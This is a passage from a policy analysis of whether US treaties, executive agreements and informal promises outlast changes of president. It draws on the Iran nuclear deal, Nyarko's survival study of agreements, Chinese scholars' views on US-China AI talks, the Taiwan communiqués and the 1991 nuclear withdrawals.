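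### Iran's enrichment after the exit

Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for another year while European governments tried, with little success, to preserve the trade Iran had expected. It then began to exceed those limits in steps.

| Date | Highest level of enrichment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67% | The limit in the deal |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | Fourteen months after the American exit |
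| January 2021 | 20% | Two weeks before Joe Biden's inauguration |
| April 2021 | 60% | Days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel |
| June 2025 | 60%, with about 440 kilograms in stock | The eve of Israeli and American strikes |

Iran's move to enrich uranium to 20% followed a law that its parliament passed in December 2020. The law also required the government to restrict inspections if sanctions remained, and Iran did so the following February. Iran could have diluted the uranium or shipped it abroad, but some of its progress was hard to reverse because its engineers would have kept what they had learned from running more advanced centrifuges.

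### The guarantee that Biden could not give

Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement alone. He also wanted to return to the nuclear deal, but that required Iran to return at the same time. He left Trump's sanctions in place as talks began. Negotiators met in Vienna from April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages because Iran refused to meet the Americans directly. The talks paused in June, when Iran elected a more hardline president, Ebrahim Raisi, and resumed at the end of November.

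Iran wanted an assurance that no later president would leave the deal again, partly out of pride and partly for economic reasons. A company deciding whether to build a refinery needs sanctions relief to last for many years, and in 2018 companies had seen it disappear in six months. If they expected another US exit in January 2025, they would stay away, and Iran would give up its uranium for little economic benefit.

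Biden's officials answered that no president could bind a successor in that way. A treaty or a statute would have needed Republican votes in a Senate divided 50–50, and a later president could probably have left even a treaty. In October 2021 Biden and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany said that the United States would stay in compliance as long as Iran did, but that promise could not reliably extend beyond his term.

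In February 2022, Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, reduced Iran's request. He told the Financial Times that Western parliaments, including the US Congress, or their speakers could at least issue a political statement committing themselves to the deal. The statement would not have been legally binding, but it would have shown Iran whether Biden's opponents would accept the agreement. They would not, and that month Ted Cruz and 32 other Republican senators warned Biden that a deal he did not submit to Congress would probably end early in the next administration.

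Negotiators reportedly also considered two guarantees that did not depend on American law, though neither would have prevented a US exit. Letting foreign companies continue their contracts for a time if the United States left again would have reduced Iran's losses. Letting Iran store its advanced centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them would have allowed it to restart quickly, giving a future president a reason to hesitate before leaving.

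The parties came close to reviving the deal in March and August 2022. In March, Russia demanded that its trade with Iran be exempt from Western sanctions over Ukraine, and Iran wanted the United States to stop listing the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, as a terrorist organisation. In August, Iran wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Then Iran's crackdown on mass protests and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal politically harder for Biden, who told someone at a campaign event in November that it was dead.

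The missing guarantee was one of several obstacles, and perhaps not the largest. But it probably made the others harder to overcome, because Iran had less reason to compromise over inspectors or the Revolutionary Guards if it expected the benefits to last only two years. By the end of Biden's term, his administration had kept all of Trump's sanctions and added hundreds of names to the lists.

### UN sanctions return, and then war

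The Security Council's part of the arrangement lasted longer than American participation. In August 2020, Trump's first administration tried to trigger snapback, which would have restored UN sanctions on Iran. Nearly every other Council member rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal. By leaving, the United States had lost the power to restore those sanctions without risking a Russian or Chinese veto.

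Britain, France and Germany still had that power and used it in August 2025, a few weeks before it was due to expire. UN sanctions returned in September under the terms of the same 2015 resolution that had endorsed Iran's sanctions relief. By then, inspectors had left Iran, after Israeli and American strikes on nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Think Tank Weekly's *Report to Congress on Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*.

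Those strikes had interrupted negotiations between Iran and Trump's second administration. Another round of talks ended when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war spread across the region, and Iran tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, until a ceasefire on 8 April.

### The Islamabad memorandum

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a fourteen-point memorandum, with Pakistan signing as witness and mediator. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces the text. The two countries declared an end to the war and gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final deal. The United States would begin lifting its naval blockade and immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports, while Iran would arrange safe passage for ships and leave its nuclear programme as it was.

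Iran seems to have learned from the US withdrawal in 2018. Under the memorandum, talks on the remaining issues would start only once Washington had begun to carry out its commitments on the blockade, the oil waivers and Iran's frozen funds. The final deal was to end all American sanctions and be endorsed by a binding Security Council resolution. But Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that ending every sanction would exceed the president's authority, because Congress had imposed some of them over missiles and human rights.

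The memorandum looked more formal than the 2015 deal, but its legal status was less clear. Congress's researchers class it as non-binding, and it has no clauses on entry into force or termination. However, both presidents signed it, and it repeatedly uses "undertakes", a verb used in binding agreements. Duncan Hollis, who once handled treaty affairs at the State Department, called its status "decidedly murky".

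The review act also applied to non-binding texts, so that ambiguity should not have affected Congress's role. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported on 15 June that senators from both parties had demanded a review. Trump said the next day that he was willing to submit the deal, and the White House sent Congress the text on 18 June. That day, Vice President JD Vance said that the administration did not think it needed Congress's approval and that it had a Justice Department opinion supporting this view. The department has apparently not published the opinion.

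Hollis and Kittrie disagree about Iran policy, but their Small Wars Journal article *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) argued that the administration was not following the act. It had apparently not sent the required certification, the secretary of state's report on verification, or the side arrangements, some of them oral, that Vance had described as "gentlemen's agreements". The Treasury also licensed sales of Iranian oil on 22 June, four days into what should have been a thirty-day wait.

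The administration may have had an argument that the act did not cover the memorandum. Before the text was public, the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) suggested that a promise only to negotiate nuclear limits later might fall outside the act. That reasoning seems not to fit the memorandum, because Iran also promised to freeze its nuclear programme and Washington promised immediate relief. An article in Just Security objected on more practical grounds that a wait of about 35 days could end the diplomacy before it began, and called for Congress to repeal the act. Congress does not appear to have voted on the memorandum before it collapsed.

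That took about three weeks. Iran resumed firing on ships in late June amid disputes over frozen funds and other terms, and the United States responded with air strikes. On 7 July the Treasury revoked the oil licence, which was due to run until 21 August, and gave companies ten days to wind down. Trump said the next day that he considered the memorandum over. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* notes that the Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time without warning, and that businesses had been right to be wary of it.

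The two governments resumed indirect contact in New York in September, but mediation had produced no significant progress by 20 November, according to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, still called the memorandum an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). An Iranian naval commander said that day that the strait remained closed.

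### Would a different deal have lasted?

The deal's legal form made it quick to leave, but a binding text would have slowed Trump only a little. If the deal had required a year's notice, he could have given it on 8 May 2018 and left by May 2019, with twenty months of his term remaining. His response to a 1955 treaty of friendship with Iran, which the Senate had approved, suggests that he would not have hesitated to break a legal obligation. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the restored sanctions violated that treaty. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered Washington to remove obstacles to trade in food, medicine and some other goods. The administration announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

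As with the Paris Agreement, Obama had little choice about the legal form of the Iran deal. Fifty-eight senators were on record against the deal, which left him 25 votes short of the 67 he needed for a treaty.

Party opposition better explains why Trump wanted to leave. Republican candidates, including Marco Rubio, were promising to repudiate the deal before it took effect. If a Democrat had won in 2016, the waivers would very probably have continued. But party opposition doesn't explain why Biden, who supported the deal, could not restore it once Iran had moved on and wanted better terms.

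Some of the opposition was about substance. Four Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, voted against their own president, and a limit that expires after fifteen years is a real weakness if Iran can simply wait. It is harder to believe that the terms alone decided the matter for Trump. His own memorandum in 2026 did not mention missiles and merely froze a nuclear programme that had grown far beyond the 2015 limits. (It was an interim text to stop a war, so the comparison is not entirely fair.)

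The president's control over sanctions relief seems to have mattered more than the deal's legal status. Iran had shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, while the United States had issued sanctions waivers that a president could end. The State Department had presented the ease of restoring sanctions as a safeguard against Iranian cheating, but it also let a president leave just as easily while Iran was complying.

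Even if Congress had repealed the sanctions statutes, that might not have protected Iran's sanctions relief. Trump based his August 2018 order reimposing sanctions on general emergency powers and on a national emergency over Iran that Bill Clinton had declared in 1995. Congress would have had to restrict those powers as well. An agreement that loosened US controls on chip exports in return for Chinese limits on AI training would have a similar weakness if a president could tighten the controls again without Congress.

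The failure in 2026 fits this explanation better than one based on legal form. Two presidents signed the memorandum, which used the language of obligation, but Trump cancelled its main economic benefit fifteen days after granting it. This time, however, Iran's attacks on shipping had given him a reason he lacked in 2018.

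## Do treaties last longer than executive agreements, and do other governments trust them more?

On average, Senate-approved treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements. The best evidence for this is a statistical study of almost eight thousand agreements. Its critics question whether Senate approval explains the difference, since the agreements that presidents send to the Senate might have lasted anyway. The Paris Agreement and the Iran deal are weak evidence about the average, because Republicans and Democrats fought over both, and few American agreements attract that much attention.

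There is much less evidence that foreign governments trust treaties more. Those governments have rarely insisted on a Senate vote, and two groups of Chinese scholars who wrote about AI talks with Washington in 2026 did not ask for one.

### How long 7,966 agreements stayed in force

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 5% were Article II treaties and the rest were executive agreements. He took them from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list of the country's binding agreements, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list.

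By 2012 about a fifth of the agreements had ended, after an average of 7.3 years. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last because it leaves out those still in force. It is also unfair to compare an agreement from 1982, which had thirty years to end, with one from 2010, which had two. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial ends while many patients are still alive.

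*Survival analysis* deals with this by calculating, for each year of an agreement's life, what share of the agreements that reached that year ended during it. An agreement from 2010 counts towards the first two years and then leaves the calculation, so the researcher doesn't have to guess when it will end. Multiplying the shares that survived each year gives the chance of lasting any given time. If 2% of agreements end in their first year and 3% of the remainder end in their second, the chance of lasting two years is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%.

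To compare treaties with executive agreements, Nyarko used a standard version of the method called the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the *hazard*, the risk that an agreement ends at age t if it has lasted until then, and h₀(t) is a baseline risk at that age. In the simplest case, x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, so a negative β means that treaties are less likely to end in any given year.

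Nyarko added other features to the model so he could compare agreements with the same subject, partner country and signing president. He also adjusted for the president's support in the Senate and for whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. In every version of the model, β was negative and statistically significant.

*Treaties in Force* does not separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, which rest on the president's authority alone and made up 5–6% of the total in earlier counts. Sole executive agreements are the weakest form, so they might have lowered the average lifespan of executive agreements. To check, Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, treating them all as sole executive agreements. Treaties still lasted substantially longer. The test favored executive agreements, since some sole executive agreements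 surely last a long time.

### From thirty years to one presidential term

To illustrate the result, Nyarko combined the most common features in his data, which describe a defence agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency. In his working paper, he estimated that such an agreement had a 15% chance of ending between 1982 and 2012 if it were a treaty and a 50% chance if it were an executive agreement.

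The figure for executive agreements is probably too high. Nyarko took both numbers from a curve of the *cumulative hazard*, which adds up the risks over time and can exceed one, so it is not a probability. The usual conversion, 1 − e^(−x), turns 0.5 into a probability of about 39% and 0.15 into about 14%. These match the 0.4 and 0.14 he reports from his survival curves, so 40% and 14% are almost certainly the better estimates.

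Suppose, for simplicity, that an executive agreement is equally likely to end in any year. If 60% last thirty years, the risk of ending is about 1.7% a year (1 − 0.60^(1/30)), or about 7% over a four-year presidential term (1 − 0.60^(4/30)).

| Typical agreement | Chance of ending within 30 years | Yearly risk | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 14% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
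| Executive agreement | 40% | 1.7% | 7% | 13% |
| Executive agreement, using the 0.5 figure | 50% | 2.3% | 9% | 17% |

By any of these figures, more than nine in ten agreements would outlast a presidential term, but it would be a mistake to tell Beijing that an AI agreement is as likely to last.

Most of the agreements in the data cover routine matters such as postal services, food aid and weather stations, which presidential candidates don't campaign against. The assumption of a constant risk is also least realistic for disputed agreements, the kind most relevant here. A disputed agreement may be quite safe under the president who made it, then at great risk during the first months of a hostile successor. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed each agreement, but that doesn't measure what happens when another president takes over.

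The data also miss several withdrawals from treaties. The sample starts in 1982, so it excludes the defence treaty with Taiwan, which Jimmy Carter ended before then, and the ABM Treaty, which dates from 1972. The data end in 2012, so the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the UN climate convention all count as survivors, although Donald Trump later moved to leave them. With data up to 2026, treaties might still prove more durable than executive agreements, but a few of the best-known survivors would count as failures.

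Nyarko's data exclude political commitments because *Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements. That leaves out the Iran nuclear deal and anything American and Chinese leaders have said to each other about AI. The data therefore can't show how long political commitments last, or whether they are less durable than executive agreements, which are themselves less durable than treaties.

### Planned endings and treaties that nobody keeps

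Four scholars discussed the study in a symposium organised by the journal that published it. Koremenos (2019) made the most damaging criticism in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, arguing that governments often intend an agreement to end.

Her example is American food aid. Under a 1954 statute, the United States made agreements, each meant to last only a few years, to supply surplus crops to poorer countries. It made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. Officials dropped tobacco and tallow from some of the later ones and changed the amounts to suit the market, but cotton remained important throughout. A similar chain in Nyarko's data would look like a series of failures, even though the cooperation never stopped.

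Governments can also make deeper promises when an agreement lasts only a few years. In 1962, coffee-growing countries agreed to limit exports to raise the price, and importing countries agreed to enforce the limits. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Neither group would have accepted the other's terms permanently, but both could accept them for a few years. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first agreement and the last.

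Koremenos tested the wider point on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions, such as volatile prices, and to have a fixed term. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample. This suggests that governments choose executive agreements for matters they expect to revisit. If so, treaties would last longer in Nyarko's data even if a Senate vote had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

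Nyarko's partial answer is that a government that doubts its partner may insist on a short term, so an expiry date can be a sign of low trust. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, acknowledges this but points out that nobody knows how often it happens or which partner the doubts are about.

AI is an uncertain subject too, so a short agreement might suit it. If the United States and China agreed to exchange reports of AI accidents for three years, they could revise the definition of an accident as the technology changed. But a fixed term would also make the agreement easier to end. If it were signed in September 2026, it would run out in September 2029, eight months into the next presidency, and the new president could let it expire without renewing it.

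Swaine's own objection is that the State Department's list doesn't record why agreements were removed. The United States may have withdrawn, which is relevant to American reliability. But the other country may have withdrawn instead, a newer agreement may have replaced the old one, or both governments may have decided they no longer needed it.

The list can also make the United States look more reliable than it is, because an agreement stays on it even if Washington breaks it or everyone has forgotten about it (Swaine calls the forgotten ones "zombie pacts"). For example, Nyarko's method would still count the UN climate convention as surviving, although the United States has stopped taking part in it.

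Nyarko's measure therefore doesn't directly measure whether the United States keeps doing what it promised. He considered measuring compliance instead, but decided against it because compliance is hard to observe and because nobody knows how to compare a breach of a tax treaty with a breach of an arms treaty. That was reasonable for a study of thousands of agreements, but it leaves out much of what a foreign government would want to know.

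### Which agreements become treaties

Presidents' choice between a treaty and an executive agreement varies with the subject. In Nyarko's data, 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the president can extradite people under any other kind of agreement. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties. Subjects also differ in how long their agreements are needed. An extradition arrangement normally has no natural end, while an agreement to hold a military exercise is finished once the exercise is over.

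Nyarko reduced this problem by comparing agreements on the same subject, but his categories were broad. He grouped 197 subjects into 38 categories, and "trade and commerce" included coffee, customs, shipping containers and investment disputes. Adding the categories hardly changed his results, so he argued that differences within categories would have to matter more than differences between them to explain the gap. That makes selection a less likely explanation, but the food-aid agreements show that even agreements that look alike can have very different intended end dates.

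Some treaties may also last because they require little. Koremenos contrasts the coffee agreement, which required the United States to police a cartel, contrary to its own free-market principles, with the international convention against racial discrimination, which required much less change in American practice. The United States approved both as treaties, but only the convention is still on the State Department's list. A long life is therefore weak evidence of a serious commitment, whatever the agreement's legal form.

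*Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018* (Taylor, 2019) describes how these choices looked from inside Congress, where Taylor had been a lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. One of its examples is the UN disability convention, which Barack Obama's administration submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Supporters said the convention restated existing US law, but the Senate did not approve it.

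In *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, Cohen (2019) hypothesizes that presidents may risk a Senate vote when an agreement is not urgent and they want senators to share responsibility for it, but use authority they already have when they need something quickly. Members of Congress may accept this if the agreement is unpopular, because the president then takes all the blame. If this hypothesis is right, the agreements that matter most to a president, and that the other party most wants to end, will tend to take the weaker forms.

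Cohen also notes that congressional-executive agreements may last about as long as treaties when Congress approves them after seeing the finished text. The ones that end sooner are mostly those that an agency made under standing authority, without another vote. This result may matter more for AI than the main one, but the evidence is thin because Congress approved few agreements after seeing the text. It suggests that a two-thirds Senate vote may be unnecessary to make an agreement last, and that much of the difference in durability may come from Congress's attention to a particular text, or from the kind of agreement that attracts such attention.

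### Does a difficult vote make a promise more credible?

The political scientist Lisa Martin has suggested why Senate approval might be linked to reliability even though a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. Winning 67 votes takes time, favours and political capital. A president who expects to break a promise has little reason to make that effort, so a foreign government that sees a president fight for a treaty can infer that the promise is serious. Economists call this *signalling*, and it works only if an insincere person would not think the effort worthwhile.

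Martin supported the argument by studying 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999, as Nyarko recounts. If presidents used executive agreements simply to get round a hostile Senate, the number of seats their party held should have predicted which form they chose. She found that the value of the relationship was a better predictor, and that presidents used treaties more when the relationship was more valuable. She judged value by the partner's wealth, the size of its economy and whether the agreement included several countries.

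Other researchers reached different conclusions. An earlier study of agreements from 1943 to 1977 found that presidents did choose between treaties and executive agreements according to their support in Congress. Oona Hathaway examined 3,119 agreements from 1980 to 2000 and attributed the pattern largely to habit. For example, Congress gave presidents wide authority over trade after the Second World War, so presidents kept making trade deals as executive agreements long afterwards. Hathaway also thinks treaties are less reliable in one respect, because many need an implementing law that Congress may never pass.

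Nyarko's working paper directly tests Martin's argument. If treaties signal commitment because they are hard to get through the Senate, they should be a stronger signal when the president is weak there, and the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be wider.

He scored the president's strength by multiplying each party's Senate seats by how consistently its members vote together, then subtracting the opposition's result from the president's party's. If the president's party held 55 seats and voted together 85% of the time, and the opposition held 45 and voted together 90% of the time, the score would be 46.75 − 40.5, or 6.25. Scores in the data ranged from −17 to 17.

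Nyarko then divided the agreements into those that presidents concluded when they were weak (a score below zero) and those they concluded when they were strong (a score above zero). A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of a comparable executive agreement's risk in the weak group (coefficient −1.315) and about 31% in the strong group (coefficient −1.171).

The difference is in the direction Martin predicted but small, and Nyarko called the evidence "merely preliminary". In most cases the president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats, so presidents needed many votes from the other party to get a treaty approved. Because the difficulty of getting approval varied so little, the test was unlikely to produce a clear result.

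Nyarko also suggests an explanation that does not depend on treaties being harder to make. In a shorter summary of the work, he compares the treaty to a child's "pinky promise". Linking little fingers takes no effort, but children who always keep such promises come to rely on them, and each child then has a reason to protect the custom. Presidents might likewise have kept treaties more faithfully than executive agreements because everyone expected them to. That custom could disappear quickly if presidents stopped observing it, and the treaty withdrawals since 2019 have probably weakened it.

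Martin's argument is also harder to apply to AI, because a foreign government can learn about a president's intentions from the choice of form only if the president could realistically have chosen differently. When a two-thirds Senate vote looks out of reach, sincere and insincere presidents will both make executive agreements or political commitments, and a foreign government can't tell them apart by the form. Obama was in roughly this position over the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. Xi Jinping would learn little about Trump's intentions, or a successor's, from the lack of a US-China treaty on AI.

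### Have other governments asked for Senate approval?

If foreign governments trusted treaties more, they would presumably ask for them. Swaine examined the three examples scholars usually give of governments doing so and found that they are weak evidence.

- **SALT II.** The Senate, not the Soviet Union, wanted this arms agreement to be a treaty. Soviet officials did object to putting some of the promises into a separate short-term protocol, but that was a dispute about content and length.
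- **The 2002 arms-reduction treaty with Russia.** Russia insisted only on a binding text, which an executive agreement would also have been. American senators demanded the treaty form.
- **American military bases in the Philippines.** The Philippine government did want the US Senate to consider a new agreement, as well as its own. Washington resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement anyway.

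Only the Philippines seems to have wanted the US Senate's approval in particular, and Philippine law was a major reason. Swaine also doubts that foreign negotiators usually know in advance which form a president will use, especially when many countries are negotiating at once.

Iran did want reassurance from Congress in 2022, but its foreign minister suggested a political statement, not a Senate vote.

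As with the Paris Agreement, support from both parties may matter more than the Senate vote, and it could explain part of the gap Nyarko measured. Treaties needed such support, while executive agreements did not, although many probably had it. He controls for the president's strength in the Senate but not for the opposition's view of each agreement.

A change of party in the White House poses little danger to a president's promises when the two parties hold similar views. As the parties move apart, foreign governments have to consider whether the other party would keep each promise, so a treaty becomes more useful as a sign that both parties support it. But the same disagreement makes a two-thirds Senate vote harder to win, so presidents would seldom be able to use treaties this way. The Senate approved only 19 treaties under Obama.

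### What a withdrawal does to later agreements

Governments react very differently to the same US withdrawal from an agreement. One theory is that, because every government can see a president leave, they will all conclude that the United States is unreliable and become more reluctant to deal with it. Other theories predict no separate effect.

Schmidt (2023) tries to explain the variation in *Damaged Relations*, arguing that governments learn mainly from what happens to them. In this account, a withdrawal harms the treaty's other members and damages their relations with the departing state, while countries that never belonged only observe it. To test this, Schmidt combined a case study with an original dataset of all the treaties registered with the United Nations, and found that the other members of an abandoned treaty later ratified fewer agreements with the state that had left.

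A finding like this needs some care, because two countries whose relations are getting worse may leave treaties and also stop making new ones. Withdrawal could then be a symptom of the quarrel as well as a cause. But it is plausible that direct experience matters more than general reputation, and this idea gives a more specific prediction about China.

China was never a party to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties, so on Schmidt's account the US withdrawals from them should have harmed Chinese trust less than Russian trust. But China does belong to the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention, and it took part in the Iran nuclear deal, so it has experienced several American reversals as a partner. The Iran deal falls outside a dataset of treaties because it was a political commitment.

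Yet China has continued to exchange informal promises with the United States, including some about AI in 2026. Schmidt measures the ratification of binding agreements, and distrust might lead governments to make political commitments instead of ending cooperation altogether. Even if Beijing expects the next president to abandon the incident channel, it can use the channel until then and lose little afterwards. It would have more reason to hesitate over a promise that required it to give something up first.

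### How Chinese scholars see American reliability

Chinese scholars have begun to discuss this in print, though politely. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai, links the failure of the Geneva talks to the change of president, noting that after Trump's inauguration the planned second round "was never placed on the agenda". It doesn't mention how slowly the talks had moved during Joe Biden's last eight months in office.

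By the May 2026 summit, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 computer chips each from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia had delivered none when the paper was written. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering.

American officials also contradicted one another. The US trade representative said chip controls had not been a major topic at the summit. Trump said the next day that the subject had not come up, and then that it had. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it would be "dumb" to sell China cutting-edge technology that it could copy. Meanwhile, a House committee had advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

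All of this happened within a single administration, most of it within a few days. The Fudan paper concludes that China is unlikely to build essential computing systems on foreign supplies it regards as unstable. The paper calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. By that standard, a president could damage American credibility long before leaving office, and a statute on AI reporting would not repair it if the government kept changing its chip policy.

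Sun Chenghao is more hopeful about changes of president. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, he argues that Washington recognises the need to engage with China on AI whichever party holds the presidency. Part of his evidence is that both sides said after the 2025 Busan meeting that they would continue to cooperate on AI. This gives Washington too much credit, since the White House fact sheet on the meeting was about trade. The agreements of May and September 2026 support Sun better, but they show that a Republican president was willing to start talks with China, not that he felt bound by what a Democrat had agreed.

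Sun is less confident about military subjects, citing "persistent deficits in strategic trust" and the difficulty of verifying compliance. Sun recommends building on principles the two countries have already accepted and cooperating first on less sensitive matters. Sun would also like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. That could help the understanding last, because several nuclear powers would then share the principle, and the others might go on observing it even if a later American president lost interest.

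In another of the essays, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that recognising a shared danger is not enough to overcome mutual suspicion, and proposes an incident channel with a narrow purpose. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction was real or faked and whether it was spreading, and would leave blame for later. In a separate essay, Dong Ting of Tsinghua warns that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. If a new administration left the American end of the channel unstaffed for a few months and an incident occurred, Beijing might take the silence for concealment.

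The scholars can draw on one long-running exchange, between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The two have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, through two changes of US president. No participant can commit a government, which may be one reason the talks have continued.

These essays are unofficial, but they are unlikely to stray far from Chinese policy, because the Tsinghua centre does research for the Foreign Ministry and other parts of the government. Officials may be blunter in private, since the essays were published in English at a time when Beijing wanted the new talks to succeed.

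Neither group asks for a treaty or a vote in Congress. Fudan University's authors want working-level contact and fairer access to chips, and Xiao and colleagues want regular dialogue and better ways to communicate in a crisis. They may have concluded that the Senate would never approve anything on AI with China. Beijing may also want to be able to back out of its own promises easily.

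## Why have some informal promises outlived the presidents who made them?

American presidents have kept several informal promises for decades, mostly because keeping them required little sacrifice and continued to suit both governments. Every president since 1979 has recognised Beijing as the government of China. Most of the short-range nuclear weapons that George H. W. Bush withdrew in 1991 have never returned to service, and the United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992. No Senate-approved treaty required any of this, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have banned all test explosions.

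Other informal promises wore away, including one about arms sales to Taiwan that American officials still cite as policy.

### Three communiqués with China

Richard Nixon, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan each issued a joint communiqué with Beijing. Dumbaugh (1998), in *Taiwan*, summarises what the United States said in each:

- **1972.** Nixon's government acknowledged that people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China, and did not challenge that view. It also said that it wanted a peaceful settlement.
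- **1979.** Carter's government recognised the People's Republic as China's sole legal government. It "acknowledged" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, a verb that stops short of agreeing.
- **1982.** Reagan's government said that it did not plan a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan.

In the 1972 text Nixon also set the eventual aim of withdrawing all American forces from Taiwan. He resigned two years later, but Gerald Ford continued the withdrawal and Carter completed it in 1979, the same year he gave up the defence treaty with Taiwan.

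Two later presidents came close to reopening the 1979 decision. Reagan campaigned in 1980 on restoring some official ties with Taiwan but dropped the idea in office. In December 2016 Donald Trump, as president-elect, took a phone call from Taiwan's president and asked why the United States had to be bound by a one-China policy without getting something in return. The following February he told Xi Jinping that he would honour the policy.

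Neither man faced a legal barrier, since a president alone decides which governments to recognise. But reversing the decision would have meant losing the embassy in Beijing, putting a large amount of trade at risk and facing retaliation from China. The US had more to lose each year as more companies and agencies came to depend on the relationship.

Officials of both parties have since settled on the formula that American policy rests on the three communiqués, the Taiwan Relations Act and the "Six Assurances" that Reagan's government gave Taiwan in 1982. These items conflict. Washington said in one of the assurances that it would not set a date for ending arms sales, but in the communiqué of the same year that it meant to reduce them.

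### How the 1982 pledge on arms sales wore away

The United States made the pledge in the sixth paragraph of the communiqué (Reagan Library, 1982). It said its arms sales would not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of the years since 1979. It also said it "intends to reduce gradually" those sales, leading over time to a final resolution, but gave no dates or figures.

Reagan's advisers did not expect the pledge to end the sales. Two days before the communiqué came out, Secretary of State George Shultz told the president that the text would let the United States keep supplying defensive equipment under the Taiwan Relations Act (Shultz, 1982, *Taiwan Arms Issue*). On the day of its release, Reagan wrote in a signed internal memorandum that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution (quoted in American Institute in Taiwan,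 *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*).

Beijing had not explicitly accepted that condition. The communiqué contains a basis for it, because the pledge opens by referring to both sides' earlier statements, which include China's policy of striving for peaceful reunification. A Chinese reader could reasonably take this as background and an American reader could take it as a condition, so each government could defend the text at home.

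Congress had already legislated in the other direction when it passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. Under the act, the president and Congress are to decide which defensive arms to supply based only on Taiwan's needs, not on Beijing's wishes.

In 1992, a decade after the pledge, George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, a sale that was hard to reconcile with its cap on quality. The largest package so far, worth about $11 billion, cleared in December 2025, according to the news report *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). *Arms sales a clear breach of promise* (2022), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts sales in 1979 at $192 million and treats that figure as the baseline for the promised reductions. The 2025 package was more than ten times the 1979 figure after adjusting for inflation, although a package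 covers several years of deliveries.

But the act does not force a president to approve any particular sale. A further package worth $14 billion had been stalled for months when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel the summit if Trump approved it. Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard (2026) reported in *Exclusive-China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* that Xi was likely to invoke the 1982 communiqué, possibly at the US National Archives. After the visit, the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, including the act (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*).

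So the 1982 pledge has not reduced the sales, but 44 years later Beijing can still use it to argue its case. That has some value to China, though much less than its negotiators wanted.

### The nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev withdrew

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced, without negotiating first, that the United States would give up most of its *tactical* nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for use on or near a battlefield. He promised to eliminate all ground-launched ones, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the US stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev announced largely matching steps on 5 October. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin made the same promises for Russia, with small changes.

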